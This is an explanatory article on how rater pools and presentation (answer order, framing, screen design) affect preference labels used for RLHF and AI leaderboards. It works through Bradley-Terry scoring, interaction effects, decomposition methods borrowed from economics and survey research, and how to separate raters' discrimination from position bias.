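# When Different Groups of Raters React Differently to How AI Outputs Are Presented

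## Preference labels, rater pools and presentation effects

A preference label records which of two AI-written answers to a prompt a rater judged better. Developers of large language models collect hundreds of thousands of these labels because many requests, such as writing a letter of condolence, have no single correct answer. Developers use the labels to train their models, and public websites use them to rank models.

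A rater's choice between two answers depends on the answers themselves, who the rater is, and how the screen presents them. A *presentation effect* is the change in a rater's choices when the order, framing or interface changes but the content stays the same. Survey researchers have studied such effects for decades. A less familiar possibility is that one group of raters reacts to the presentation more strongly than another, or in the opposite direction. This matters whenever a developer measures an effect in one group and corrects for it in another.

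### One prompt, two answers, one choice

*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) describes how the chip company Nvidia collected one set of labels. Annotators first scored each of two responses separately on five-point scales for helpfulness, correctness and a few other qualities. They then compared the two, using six grades from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better". The researchers deliberately left out a tie option so that annotators would look harder at small differences. Annotators could decline to choose only by marking both responses as invalid.

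Three to five people judged each pair independently. Wang and colleagues averaged the three judgments closest to each other and rounded the result. They discarded pairs where those three judgments spanned more than two points on the scale, which removed a tenth of the tasks. They also excluded the 22% of pairs whose average was zero from the training data, leaving 7,118 pairs. Agreement between annotators, measured by Cohen's kappa (1 is perfect, 0 is chance), rose from 0.49 to 0.88 over these steps, though some of that rise is automatic because the procedure removes judgments that disagree.

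Chatbot Arena, a public website now called Arena, collects a simpler label. A visitor writes a prompt, sees two models' answers side by side and presses one of four buttons: the left is better, the right is better, tie, or both are bad. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analyzes 1.26 million Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models that had not changed. The share of "both are bad" votes on the same pair rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. Among votes that picked a winner, the stronger model's share showed no trend in 2024, when visitors cast most of the votes. Comparisons were therefore more stable than absolute verdicts, which is a good reason to ask raters for comparisons.

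### From choices to scores

A pile of separate choices becomes useful once a formula turns it into scores. The usual formula is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each answer (or each AI model) a quality score *s*, and it makes the probability that a rater picks A over B depend only on the difference between the two scores:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B))

The same statement is simpler in *log-odds*. The odds of a choice are its probability divided by the probability of the other choice, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. In the Bradley-Terry model, the log-odds of picking A equal s_A − s_B. Log-odds of 0 mean a 50% probability, 1 means about 73%, and 2 means about 88%. Negative values mirror these, so −1 means about 27%. The same step in log-odds changes the percentage less the further it is from 0. Going from 0 to 1 adds about 23 percentage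 points, while going from 2 to 3 adds about 7.

Developers use the Bradley-Terry formula to train a *reward model*, a language model with a final layer that outputs a single number for a prompt and an answer. For each labelled pair, the training program subtracts the rejected answer's reward from the chosen answer's reward and uses the formula to convert the difference into a probability. The penalty is the negative logarithm of that probability. It is 0.69 when the rewards are equal and 0.13 when the chosen answer's reward is higher by 2. Training lowers the total penalty, which raises the rewards of preferred answers and lowers those of rejected ones. The developers then tune the chatbot to write answers that earn high rewards. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

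A leaderboard uses the same formula with one score per AI model instead of one per answer. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) chooses the scores that best fit all the votes, with one model's score fixed at zero because only the differences between scores matter. A model's rank is one plus the number of models whose confidence interval is entirely above its own. In January 2024 the site had about 240,000 votes. Two years later LMArena (2026), the company that grew out of it, claimed more than 5 million monthly users and named OpenAI, Google and xAI among the labs that use its evaluations. By June its paid evaluation service had reached $100 million in annualized revenue, according to *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026).

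The Bradley-Terry formula has no term for the rater or the screen, so if either one affects the choices, the effect ends up in the fitted scores. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) gives an example in which the probability of a choice shifts from 0.50 to 0.53. The fitted rewards then differ by 0.12 in log-odds when they should be equal. This difference is negligible for one pair, but if the shift favours the same kind of answer across a whole class of prompts, the reward model learns to favour that kind of answer too, and tuning the chatbot against it can enlarge the bias. Shifts that favour each side equally often largely cancel.

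### Who the raters are

A *rater pool* is the group of people or models who supply the labels, along with how they were recruited and filtered. Pools vary widely in size. Chiang and colleagues list 143 people for the 338,704 conversations in an early dataset from the AI company Anthropic, and about 90,000 people for the 243,329 conversations in their own dataset.

Researchers have studied crowdworkers more than any other group of raters. *Improving Annotation Quality* (Beck, 2025) describes how a researcher or company posts small jobs at a fixed price on a platform such as Amazon Mechanical Turk or Prolific, and workers choose the ones they want. The workers therefore select themselves rather than being drawn at random from a population, though requesters may add entry conditions. The labels are cheap and arrive quickly.

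Contractors get the work through a labelling company. Nvidia, for example, had its vendor Scale AI distribute each HelpSteer2 task. Domain experts, such as doctors or lawyers, are chosen for their knowledge and take part either by invitation or because their employer needs the labels. They are scarce and expensive. The two groups now overlap, since some firms specialise in finding experts for hire. Sacra's *Arena as Nielsen for LLMs*, a market-research note, contrasts Scale's managed labelling with Mercor, which supplies paid experts for RLHF, and with Arena, which does not pay its voters directly. Beck finds no systematic comparison of these kinds of annotator that a developer could use to choose between them.

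Ordinary users are the largest and least controlled pool. Arena's voters volunteer and write their own prompts. Chatbot companies also ask their customers to compare answers. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reproduces a screen where ChatGPT asked the book's author to choose between two answers with nearly identical content. Language models also serve as raters, and *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that they too favour answers in certain positions, especially when the two answers are close in quality.

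### Order, framing and interface

An *order effect* is the share of raters who choose an answer when it comes first minus the share who choose the same answer when it comes second. A positive figure means that raters favour the first position. (Labels also change with the sequence of items over a whole session, as Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2024), in *Order Effects in Annotation Tasks*, found, but that is a different phenomenon with a confusingly similar name.)

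HelpSteer2-Preference shows what such an effect might look like and how hard it is to confirm. Across all annotators, Response 2 won 41.6% of the tasks and Response 1 won 36.5%, a gap of 5.1 points. Among pairs with a winner, Response 2 won 53% of the time, or 0.13 in log-odds. Verdicts of "slightly better" account for 3.7 points of the gap.

Wang and colleagues suggest either that the annotators favoured whichever response they read last, or that stronger models wrote more of the second responses, in which case the annotators were right to prefer them. The separate helpfulness scores show nearly the same gap (39.3% of tasks favoured Response 2 and 33.9% Response 1), which fits the second explanation. But those scores came from a task that presented the responses in the same order, so a preference for the later response could have affected them too. Showing every pair in both orders would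 test this, but this dataset has each pair in only one order. If position explained the whole gap, the order effect would be −5.1 points. The effect could also be zero, or larger than the gap if stronger models wrote more of the first responses.

*Framing* is the wording or information around the answers. Haverals and Martin (2025), in *The human-authorship halo*, varied only the stated author. They took passages from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which retells one anecdote in many styles, and had GPT-4 write its own version of each. Then they asked 556 people which of two passages better matched a given style. People picked the AI passage 55.3% of the time with no author named, 47.8% with truthful labels and 61.5% with the labels swapped. The difference of 13.7 points (0.56 in log-odds) between the two labelled conditions is a framing effect, because the texts were the same in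 both. Position does not explain it either, since Haverals and Martin randomised left and right. The task was narrower than usual preference labelling because people judged how well each passage fit a style, not which one they liked.

The *interface* is the screen's layout, its buttons and the way it divides the work. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* calls interface design more an art than a science, because researchers have hardly studied the effects of small changes. The clearest experiment concerns labels for single texts, not comparisons. In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) recruited 917 people in the United States through Prolific and asked them whether tweets contained hate speech and whether they contained offensive language. They randomly assigned each person to one of five screen designs, all with the same 3,000 tweets and the same definitions.

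| Screen design | Offensive language | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| Both questions on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all for offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| All tweets for offensive language, then all for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% |

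Splitting one screen into two raised the share of tweets labelled offensive by about 7 points. Asking a question second instead of first also reduced its positive labels in three of the four possible comparisons. Kern and colleagues suspect that the single screen, which gave the lowest figures in both columns, is the most common design in practice because it takes the fewest clicks.

The differences carried over into models trained on the labels. Kern and colleagues trained a text classifier (BERT) on the labels from each design and compared the classifiers' predictions on offensive language, using a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Agreement among the classifiers from the four split designs was 0.86 to 0.90, but their agreement with the one-screen classifier was only 0.68 to 0.75. Because annotators were randomly assigned to designs, the screen is the likely cause. All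 the annotators came from one platform in one country, so the averages don't show whether a different pool would have reacted to the screens in the same way.

### Two errors that add up

The simplest way to use preference labels is to ignore differences between raters and the effects of presentation. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) explain that the standard procedure assumes that each person has a preference, that the task captures it, and that combining many labels recovers the truth when people disagree. They found one annotator who had scored the same exchange, "Hello" followed by a polite greeting, at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) describe a related assumption, that the interface either does not matter or is already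 good enough. In their experiments, people compared pairs of driving paths, and changing only the question shifted their choices in some settings.

Researchers who do allow for error usually sort it into separate boxes. Beck divides the literature on label quality into factors that belong to the annotator and decisions that belong to the design of the task. His own experiments found an influence of each kind, the annotator's first language and the split between one screen and two. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, write such a division as a sum:

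error = difficulty of the item + stable tendency of the annotator + situational noise

The sum holds on an underlying scale such as log-odds, and a further formula converts it into percentages. They fitted a model of this kind to judgments by four annotators on whether one sentence follows from another. Items varied most (a standard deviation of 0.74 in log-odds), annotators less (0.30) and rounds of labelling least (0.22). The situational term stands for passing states such as fatigue or a noisy room. Order and screen design have no term of their own, but the natural way to include them in a comparison of two answers is to add one more:

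log-odds of choosing A = (s_A − s_B) + rater term + presentation term

Here the rater term is how far this rater's taste departs from the average, and the presentation term is, say, a bonus for the second position that is the same for everybody. The equation has no *interaction*, meaning a term that makes the size of the bonus depend on who is rating. Chew and colleagues allow some interactions elsewhere in their framework, for instance between particular annotators and the people who check their labels, but none between annotators and how the task appears on the screen. If the simple sum is correct, a developer can measure the presentation term once, in any pool of raters, and subtract the same amount when a different pool takes over.

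## What it means for rater pool and presentation to interact

The simple sum fails when the effect of the presentation depends on who is rating. In an invented example, crowdworkers and domain experts compare the same two answers, A and B. A coin toss decides for each person which answer comes first. The table shows the percentage of people who choose A.

| | A first | A second | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
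| Crowdworkers | 70% | 50% | +20 points |
| Experts | 62% | 66% | −4 points |
| Crowdworkers minus experts | +8 points | −16 points | 24 points |

The order effect is +20 points for crowdworkers and −4 points for experts. The interaction is the difference between the two, 20 − (−4) = 24 points. The bottom row gives the same result. Crowdworkers choose A 8 points more often than experts do when A comes first and 16 points less often when it comes second, and 8 − (−16) = 24. The interaction can therefore be described either as the order effect depending on the pool or as the gap between the pools depending on the order.

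### Adding the missing term

With an interaction, the model has four parts:

share choosing A = mean + pool term + presentation term + interaction term

The mean of the four percentages is 62. Crowdworkers average 60% over the two orders and experts average 64%, so the pool term is −2 for crowdworkers and +2 for experts. The two pools together average 66% with A first and 58% with A second, so the presentation term is +4 with A first and −4 with A second. Without an interaction, the model predicts 62 − 2 + 4 = 64% for crowdworkers who see A first. The actual figure is 70%, and the interaction term is the 6-point difference. The other three predictions (56%, 68% and 60%) are also off by 6 points, and the sizes of the four errors add up to the 24-point interaction.

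Choosing other values for the pool and presentation terms would not help, because adding them always gives both pools the same order effect. Here that shared effect is +8 points, which is too small for crowdworkers and has the wrong sign for experts.

A developer who tested an equal mix of crowdworkers and experts would also measure +8 points. If experts supplied 90% of the labels, the result would be 0.1 × 20 + 0.9 × (−4) = −1.6 points. A pooled order effect is an average weighted by each pool's share of the labels, so it changes with the mix even if nobody's behaviour changes.

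With five experts to every crowdworker, the pooled effect is zero. A wins 63.3% of the time in either position, so a developer who looks only at the combined data sees no sign of a problem. The crowdworkers' labels still contain a 20-point order effect, which will show up in the combined data if the labelling company hires more crowdworkers or gives them most of the prompts on one topic. Opposite effects can also cancel within a single pool. The experts' −4 might be an effect of −4 for every expert, or +10 for half of them and −18 for the other half.

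### Taste, size and direction

Two pools of raters can disagree about the answers but react the same way to their order. The next table has the same results for the crowdworkers but different ones for the experts.

| How the experts differ | Experts, A first | Experts, A second | Experts' order effect | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They like A more | 80% | 60% | +20 points | 0 |
| Their order effect is smaller | 66% | 62% | +4 points | 16 points |
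| Their order effect is reversed | 62% | 66% | −4 points | 24 points |

In the top row, experts choose A 10 points more often than crowdworkers in both orders, so the additive model fits perfectly. This is a difference in taste, or perhaps in knowledge, and a developer may well want to keep it. If experts instead chose A 58% of the time when it came first and 62% when it came second, they would average 60%, the same as the crowdworkers, but the interaction would be 24 points. Comparing two pools' average choices therefore doesn't show whether they react differently to the order.

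When the order effects differ only in size, any mix of the two pools has an effect between +4 and +20. Correcting everyone by the pooled figure undercorrects the crowdworkers' labels and overcorrects the experts', but the correction is in the right direction for both. When the effects differ in sign, the pooled correction makes one pool's labels worse. A difference in sign is also more robust, because a difference in size can shrink or disappear when a researcher switches from percentages to log-odds.

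### Why the gap has no unique split

Suppose one batch of labels comes from crowdworkers who saw response A first, and another comes from experts who saw it second. A wins 70% of comparisons in one batch and 66% in the other. The usual way to find out how much of the 4-point gap comes from the raters and how much from the presentation is to change one thing at a time.

| What changes first | Steps | Due to raters | Due to presentation |
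|---|---|---|---|
| The pool | 70% → 62% → 66% | +8 points | −4 points |
| The order | 70% → 50% → 66% | −16 points | +20 points |

Both rows use correct figures and add up to 4 points, but the raters widen the gap in one and narrow it in the other. The economist Martin Biewen (2012) proves in *Additive Decompositions with Interaction Effects* that the contributions in such a decomposition are the same for every sequence of steps only if all the interactions are zero. He compares the problem to a result that two people can achieve only together, where it makes no sense to ask what percentage each contributed.

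The disagreement can be large in real data. Biewen divided the rise in German income inequality between 1999/2000 and 2005/2006 among changes in labour market pay, changes in the tax system and everything else. Across the six possible sequences of these three factors, labour market pay accounted for between 22% and 35% of the rise, and tax changes for between 13% and 28%.

Biewen's remedy is to report the interaction as a separate part. Experts who see A second choose it 66% of the time. Changing only the pool gives 50%, which is 16 points lower, and changing only the order gives 62%, which is 4 points lower. If these two effects simply added up, crowdworkers who see A first would choose it 46% of the time. They actually choose it 70% of the time, so the interaction contributes +24 points. The two rows of the table above come from adding these 24 points either to the raters' −16 or to the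 presentation's −4.

This three-part split no longer depends on the sequence, but it does depend on the starting point. A developer starting from crowdworkers who see A first would divide the same 4-point gap into +8 for the raters, +20 for the presentation and −24 for the interaction, so only the size of the interaction stays the same.

### Kitagawa and Oaxaca-Blinder

Social scientists have used splits of this kind for decades. Oaxaca and Sierminska (2025), in *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa*, trace them to the sociologist Evelyn Kitagawa, who in 1955 wanted to explain why two populations had different death rates. One population might be older, or people of the same age might die at different rates in the two populations. Kitagawa published a two-part version, with one component for composition and one for rates, and a three-part version that adds their interaction. In 1973 the economists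 Alan Blinder and Ronald Oaxaca, who didn't know of Kitagawa's work, developed a similar method for wage gaps. They used regression to separate differences in workers' characteristics, such as education, from differences in what employers pay for those characteristics.

Preference labels fit the same scheme if "composition" means how often each pool sees A first. Say crowdworkers see A first in 80% of tasks and experts in 40%. With the percentages from the original example, crowdworkers choose A 66% of the time overall and experts 64.4%, a gap of 1.6 points. The three-part method, with experts as the reference group, divides it as follows:

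- composition: (0.8 − 0.4) × (−4) = −1.6 points
- rates: 0.4 × 8 + 0.6 × (−16) = −6.4 points
- interaction: (0.8 − 0.4) × 24 = +9.6 points

Kitagawa's two-part version uses simple averages of the two pools instead of a reference group. It attributes 0.4 × 8 = +3.2 points to composition and −1.6 to rates, so the contribution of the layout is negative in one version and positive in the other. According to Oaxaca and Sierminska, Kitagawa's method and the regression method give the same result when the outcome has two values, the explanatory variables are categories and the regression is ordinary linear regression. A choice between two answers shown in two positions meets the first two conditions, so switching to a linear regression would not resolve the difference in sign.

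In the formula, the interaction's contribution is the difference in composition multiplied by the difference in order effects, so it is zero when the pools have the same composition. If both pools see A first half the time, for example, the whole gap between them (60% against 64%) comes from the difference in their rates. Their order effects still differ by 24 points, but this doesn't distort the comparison.

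Many economists use a two-part version of the Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition that adds the interaction to one of the other parts. In their lecture slides *Decomposition methods*, Giesecke and Jann warn that ignoring important interactions may make the results misleading. In Biewen's example from Germany, the average log wage was 0.145 higher in services than in other sectors. Differences in workers' characteristics accounted for 0.083 of this gap, differences in the pay for those characteristics for another 0.083, and the interaction for −0.021. Part of the negative interaction arose because women earned less in services and also made up more of the workforce there. Biewen sees no good reason to attribute this to characteristics alone or to pay alone.

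### Averaging the two paths

Another solution is to calculate the contributions for every possible order and average them. Audoly, McGee and colleagues (2025) recommend this method in *A Practitioner's Note on the Shapley-Owen-Shorrocks Decomposition*. It comes from game theory, where it divides a jointly earned payoff among the players. For the gap between 70% and 66%, the raters contribute (8 − 16) / 2 = −4 points and the presentation contributes (−4 + 20) / 2 = +8 points.

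Audoly and colleagues justify the average by four properties that no other method combines. The contributions add up to the total, the order does not matter, a factor that never changes the outcome gets zero, and the contributions to a weighted sum of outcomes are the same weighted sums of the contributions to each outcome. When two inputs matter only in combination, as in one of their worked examples, each gets half of the joint effect.

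The equal split follows from the requirement to treat both factors alike, a choice that no experiment could confirm or refute. The mathematics is sound, but it does not show that half of the interaction really belongs to the raters. The +8 points for presentation are again the order effect in an equal mix of the two pools, and neither pool shows that effect. A developer who can redesign the screen but must keep the same crowdworkers needs to know the effect for crowdworkers, which is +20 points. The average is a reasonable convention when someone insists on exactly two numbers, though Audoly and colleagues caution against reading contributions as proportions when some of them are negative, as the raters' −4 is here.

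### Who sees which layout

An interaction also differs from a correlation between who rates and what they see. Two pools could behave identically, each choosing A 70% of the time when it comes first and 50% when it comes second. If crowdworkers see A first in 80% of tasks and experts in 40%, A wins 66% of the time among crowdworkers and 58% among experts. The 8-point gap looks like a difference in taste but comes entirely from how often each pool saw A first. Something similar could happen if experts saw the answers side by side on desktop computers while crowdworkers scrolled through them on their phones.

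*Decomposing mental health inequities*, a 2026 study of ethnic and gender gaps in the UK, distinguishes *differential exposure*, where groups live in different circumstances, from *differential vulnerability*, where the same circumstances affect them differently. With raters, showing a layout mainly to one pool creates differential exposure, and choosing the layout at random for every task removes it. Random assignment doesn't remove differential vulnerability, so crowdworkers and experts can see the same mix of layouts and still have order effects of +20 and −4.

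In the extreme case, every crowdworker sees A first and every expert sees A second. The developer then knows only two of the four percentages, 70% and 66%. These could come from the original example, with its 24-point interaction, or equally from two pools with identical tastes, an order effect of +4 points in both, and no interaction. Collecting more labels in the same way would not distinguish the two cases.

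### Selection and measurement in mixed-mode surveys

Survey researchers get a half-empty table like this when they run a *mixed-mode survey*, in which some people answer online, some by telephone and some in person. The groups may give different answers because different people end up in each mode (a *selection effect*). They may also differ because the same person would answer differently in another mode (a *measurement effect*), for example by giving a more respectable answer to an interviewer.

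Vannieuwenhuyze, Loosveldt and Molenberghs (2014), in *Evaluating Mode Effects in Mixed-Mode Survey Data Using Covariate Adjustment Models*, describe the problem by imagining two answers for every person, one in each mode. The survey records only the answer in the mode the person used. The observed difference between the two groups is the selection effect minus the measurement effect, so a small difference might mean both effects are small or both are large.

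Additional data can fill in a missing cell. In *A Method for Evaluating Mode Effects in Mixed-mode Surveys* (2010), the same three researchers combined two Dutch samples from the European Social Survey. Interviewers questioned everyone in one sample in person, while people in the other could choose the web, the telephone or a personal interview. To see how the method works, suppose 60% of the in-person sample say they are interested in politics. In the other sample, 40% of people choose a personal interview, and 54% of those say they are interested. If the two samples are alike, (60 − 0.4 × 54) / 0.6 = 64% of the remaining people would have said so in person. If only 58% of them say so online or by telephone, the measurement effect is −6 points.

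With the real data, Vannieuwenhuyze and colleagues found a measurement effect: people who chose the web or telephone would have reported more interest in politics, and called it less complicated, if interviewed in person. They also found a selection effect, in that people who chose a personal interview found politics more complicated than the others did. Neither effect was clear for voting. The method depends on the two samples being comparable, but the response rate was about 7 percentage points lower in the sample that was offered a choice. The researchers also note that their measurement effect applies only to people who chose the web or telephone, so whether it holds for those who preferred a personal interview is unknown.

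Assigning modes at random does not fully solve the problem, because people can still refuse to take part. Buelens, van der Laan and colleagues (2012), in *Disentangling mode-specific selection and measurement bias in social surveys*, randomly assigned 8,800 people in the Netherlands to one of four modes. Response rates were 61% for in-person interviews, 49% for paper, 45% for telephone and 29% for the web. Interviewers then approached the whole sample again, mostly in person, and the researchers used these later answers to adjust for differences between the people who had responded to each mode in the first round.

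Buelens and colleagues also had to decide whose measurement effect to estimate, because about a quarter of the sample had no registered telephone number. The telephone's measurement effect can be defined for only the people with a number or for everybody. They preferred the narrower definition, partly because it is debatable whether someone without a telephone can have a telephone measurement error. The choice made little difference to their results. As with Biewen's three factors, the three parts of their total (coverage, nonresponse and measurement) allowed six decompositions. They used only two, because the other four needed quantities that the experiment could not easily supply.

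The choice mattered more in the 2014 study by Vannieuwenhuyze and colleagues. They used a Belgian survey that asked people by post what they thought of surveys, and then sent interviewers to those who had not replied. On a five-point scale, people who had replied by post would have answered 0.15 to 0.23 points more positively to an interviewer. For people who answered only when an interviewer came, the difference between the interview and the postal form was 0.03 to 0.11 points. The researchers suggest that this may be an interaction, in which the interviewer had more influence on people willing to reply by post.

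The evidence for this interaction is weak. To estimate the missing answers, Vannieuwenhuyze and colleagues assumed that the mode affected people's opinions only through how pleasant they said it was to take part. Their formula uses the same difference in reported pleasure for both groups, so the apparent interaction comes entirely from a closer link between pleasure and opinion among the postal respondents. When they adjusted for age, education and similar characteristics, they found almost no measurement effects, and the one clear exception went in the opposite direction. The data cannot show whether either set of assumptions is true.

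*Assessing the Use of Mode Preference as a Covariate* (Vandenplas, Loosveldt and Vannieuwenhuyze, 2016) names the interaction between selection and measurement effects as a disadvantage of mixed-mode surveys. *Adjusting measurement bias in sequential mixed-mode surveys using re-interview data* (2015) describes the simplest correction as a fixed adjustment to every answer that did not come from the preferred mode. The interaction undermines this correction because a fixed adjustment is right for everyone only if the mode affects everyone equally.

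Comparing answers within each mode does not solve the problem either. Tomova, Silverwood and colleagues (2025), in *How can the use of different modes of survey data collection introduce bias?*, give the example of a study on whether education leads people to use the internet more. Both education and internet use make people more likely to answer online. People who answer online despite having little education therefore tend to be heavy internet users, which makes the effect of education look too small within the online group. Tomova and colleagues suggest using an estimate of the measurement effect from an experiment that randomised the mode, provided the estimate also applies to the people in the new study.

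For preference labels, the missing cells are easier to fill. A crowdworker is unlikely to turn down a task because answer A comes first, so randomising the order within each pool gives all four percentages directly. Changing the interface is riskier, because people who dislike the new screen can stop working, which changes who is in the pool. One safeguard is to have the same people work under both conditions. *The use of within-subject experiments for estimating measurement effects in mixed-mode surveys* (Klausch, Schouten and Hox, 2014) examines this approach for surveys. Even with all four percentages, a developer still has to specify which raters the effect describes, because moving A from second place to first adds 20 points among crowdworkers, subtracts 4 among experts and adds 8 in an equal mix.

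## Susceptibility and weak discrimination are easily confused

A large order effect may occur because raters react strongly to position, or because they can barely tell the answers apart, in which case even a slight preference for one position decides many of their choices. To separate these explanations, a model needs one number for *discrimination*, which is how strongly a rater's choices follow real differences in quality, and another for how strongly position affects those choices.

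### One number for quality, another for position

Let d be the gap in quality between the better answer and the worse one. The model then has two lines:

log-odds of choosing the better answer = s × d + b, when it comes first

log-odds of choosing the better answer = s × d − b, when it comes second

The gap d is the difference between the two quality scores in the Bradley-Terry formula. The letter s, now without a subscript, stands for discrimination, and the order shift b is positive when raters favour the first position. If s is 1 and b is 0, the model is the ordinary Bradley-Terry formula, and if s is 0, choices do not depend on quality. *OSCAR* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies the same formula to language models that judge other models' answers, with extra terms for answer length and for answers from the judge's own model family.

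To interpret the two numbers, suppose a rater's impression of how much better the first answer is than the second equals the true difference plus a random error. A neutral rater picks the first answer whenever the impression is above zero, while a rater who favours the first position picks it even if it seems slightly worse, up to some margin. If the errors follow a logistic distribution (a bell curve with slightly heavy tails), this produces exactly the two lines above. Discrimination s is 1 divided by the spread of the errors, and b is the margin divided by the same spread.

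Psychologists call this approach signal detection theory. Laubrock (2026) explains in *Represented but misread* that it separates a judge's *sensitivity*, the ability to tell signal from noise, from the *criterion*, the tendency to give one answer more readily than the other. In a comparison of two answers, s × d corresponds to sensitivity and b to the criterion. (Sensitivity is usually written d′, which is not the same as the gap d.) *Developing Bayesian adaptive methods for estimating sensitivity thresholds* describes an observer who must say which of two intervals contained a signal. With a sensitivity of 1 and no bias, the observer is right about 76% of the time, whichever interval contained the signal. A bias towards one interval raises accuracy when the signal is there and lowers it when the signal is in the other.

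Laubrock measured sensitivity separately from the criterion in language models judging whether a human or an AI had written a text. The models' answers often ranked the texts in the wrong order. A bias towards answering "human" cannot explain this, because it shifts the criterion equally for all texts.

### The same shift, twice the order effect

Suppose experts and novices have the same order shift, b = 0.4, but experts discriminate four times as well. Both groups compare two answers whose quality differs by 1.

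| | s | b | Choose the better answer when it is first | When it is second | Order effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 2 | 0.4 | 91.7% | 83.2% | 8.5 points |
| Novices | 0.5 | 0.4 | 71.1% | 52.5% | 18.6 points |

Position moves both pools by the same amount in log-odds. The novices look more susceptible because their order effect is more than twice as large in percentage points. The experts' percentage changes less because their log-odds start further from 0, at 2 instead of 0.5.

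When the two answers are equally good, d is 0 and discrimination drops out of the model. Both pools then choose whichever answer comes first about 60% of the time, an order effect of 19.7 points. Pairs of nearly equal quality therefore show whether the shifts differ. The pool with the larger order effect on these pairs can have the smaller one when the quality gap is wider. If the experts' shift were 0.6, their order effect would be 12.9 points at a gap of 1, below the novices' 18.6, but 29.1 points on equal pairs, above the novices' 19.7.

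*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* reports that position sways language models most when the answers are close in quality. A constant shift in log-odds predicts the same pattern. The experts' order effect falls from 19.7 points at a gap of 0 to 8.5 at a gap of 1 and 1.4 at a gap of 2, although the shift, b, is 0.4 throughout. The finding shows that position matters more in difficult comparisons only if the shift in log-odds is also larger in those comparisons.

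A developer who has both percentages for a pair can calculate the effects of quality and position separately. The average of the two log-odds is s × d, and half their difference is b. The experts' 91.7% and 83.2% are log-odds of 2.4 and 1.6, which give 2.0 for quality and 0.4 for position. The novices' log-odds are 0.9 and 0.1, which give 0.5 for quality and 0.4 for position.

Equal pairs have to appear in both orders too, because raters may agree on a preference between answers that the developer considers equal. *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (2026) separates cases where the same content wins twice from cases where the same position wins twice, and only the latter point to an order effect. However they are ordered, equal pairs contain no information about discrimination. *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (2026) makes this explicit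 by assuming that the quality scores are not all identical. Estimating both s and b therefore requires some pairs that clearly differ in quality.

### Interactions that a change of scale removes

The experts and novices show an interaction of 18.6 − 8.5 = 10.1 points in percentages but none in log-odds. The psychologist Geoffrey Loftus described this problem in *On interpretation of interactions* (1978), a paper on memory research. He imagined an experiment that tests people's recall after 5 and after 20 seconds under two conditions, with recall dropping further in one of them. The larger drop doesn't establish that people forget faster in that condition, because the percentage of correct answers is only an indirect measure of the information left in memory, and the curve that connects the two is usually unknown. Loftus drew four possible curves. Under two of them, people forgot faster in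 that condition. Under the third they forgot equally fast in both, and under the fourth they forgot more slowly.

In *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011) use an everyday example to show that equal differences on one scale can be unequal on another. On a 100 km trip, speeding up by 10 km/h saves 30 minutes from 40 km/h but only about 14 minutes from 60 km/h. They call an interaction *removable* if some increasing transformation of the scale makes it disappear. After examining citations, textbooks and published articles and questioning students and faculty, they concluded that experimental psychologists were generally unaware of the problem. *Precise Answers to Vague Questions* lists binary outcomes, such as a choice between two answers, among the situations the problem affects.

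One could reply that preference data have a natural scale, because the Bradley-Terry formula is written in log-odds. Loftus accepts this kind of argument when the exact curve is known. Knowing only that the curve is S-shaped is not enough, because an S-shaped curve can remove the same interactions as any other increasing curve. Whether log-odds are the right scale is therefore an empirical question. If they are, b should be the same for pairs with small, medium and large quality gaps.

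Some interactions remain under every increasing transformation of the scale. In the earlier example, crowdworkers chose answer A 70% of the time when it came first and 50% when it came second, while experts chose it 62% and 66% of the time. Such a transformation can change the distance between each group's two figures but not which is larger, so the crowdworkers' order effect stays positive and the experts' stays negative.

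Some differences in the size of an order effect also hold on any scale. If the experts had chosen A 66% and 62% of the time, both pools would have positive order effects, but the experts' figures would lie between the crowdworkers' 50% and 70%. Any increasing transformation keeps them there, so the crowdworkers' effect would always be larger. The novices' range (52.5% to 71.1%) doesn't overlap with the experts' (83.2% to 91.7%), which is why converting to log-odds can make their effects equal. A difference in size is easiest to trust when the two pools choose an answer about equally often on average.

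### Equal in log-odds, fourfold in quality

Loftus's rule assumes that both pools' figures go through the same transformation. Another natural way to express susceptibility is to divide each pool's shift by its own discrimination. The result, b/s, is the rater's margin in units of quality. It is 0.4 / 2 = 0.2 for the experts and 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8 for the novices. A better answer in second position wins a majority of experts once its advantage exceeds 0.2, and a majority of novices once it exceeds 0.8.

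| Measure of susceptibility | Experts | Novices | What a developer can use it for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points, at a quality gap of 1 | 8.5 | 18.6 | Estimating how many labels depend on the order |
| Log-odds (b) | 0.4 | 0.4 | Adding a position term to the Bradley-Terry formula |
| Units of quality (b/s) | 0.2 | 0.8 | Finding out how much worse an answer can be and still win |

So the same two pools can be equally susceptible, differ about twofold, or differ fourfold, depending on the measure. A claim that two pools are equally susceptible means little without a stated scale. The unit of quality is arbitrary, since doubling every quality score and halving every s leaves all predicted choices unchanged. That rescaling doubles both margins, but the novices' margin is still four times the experts'.

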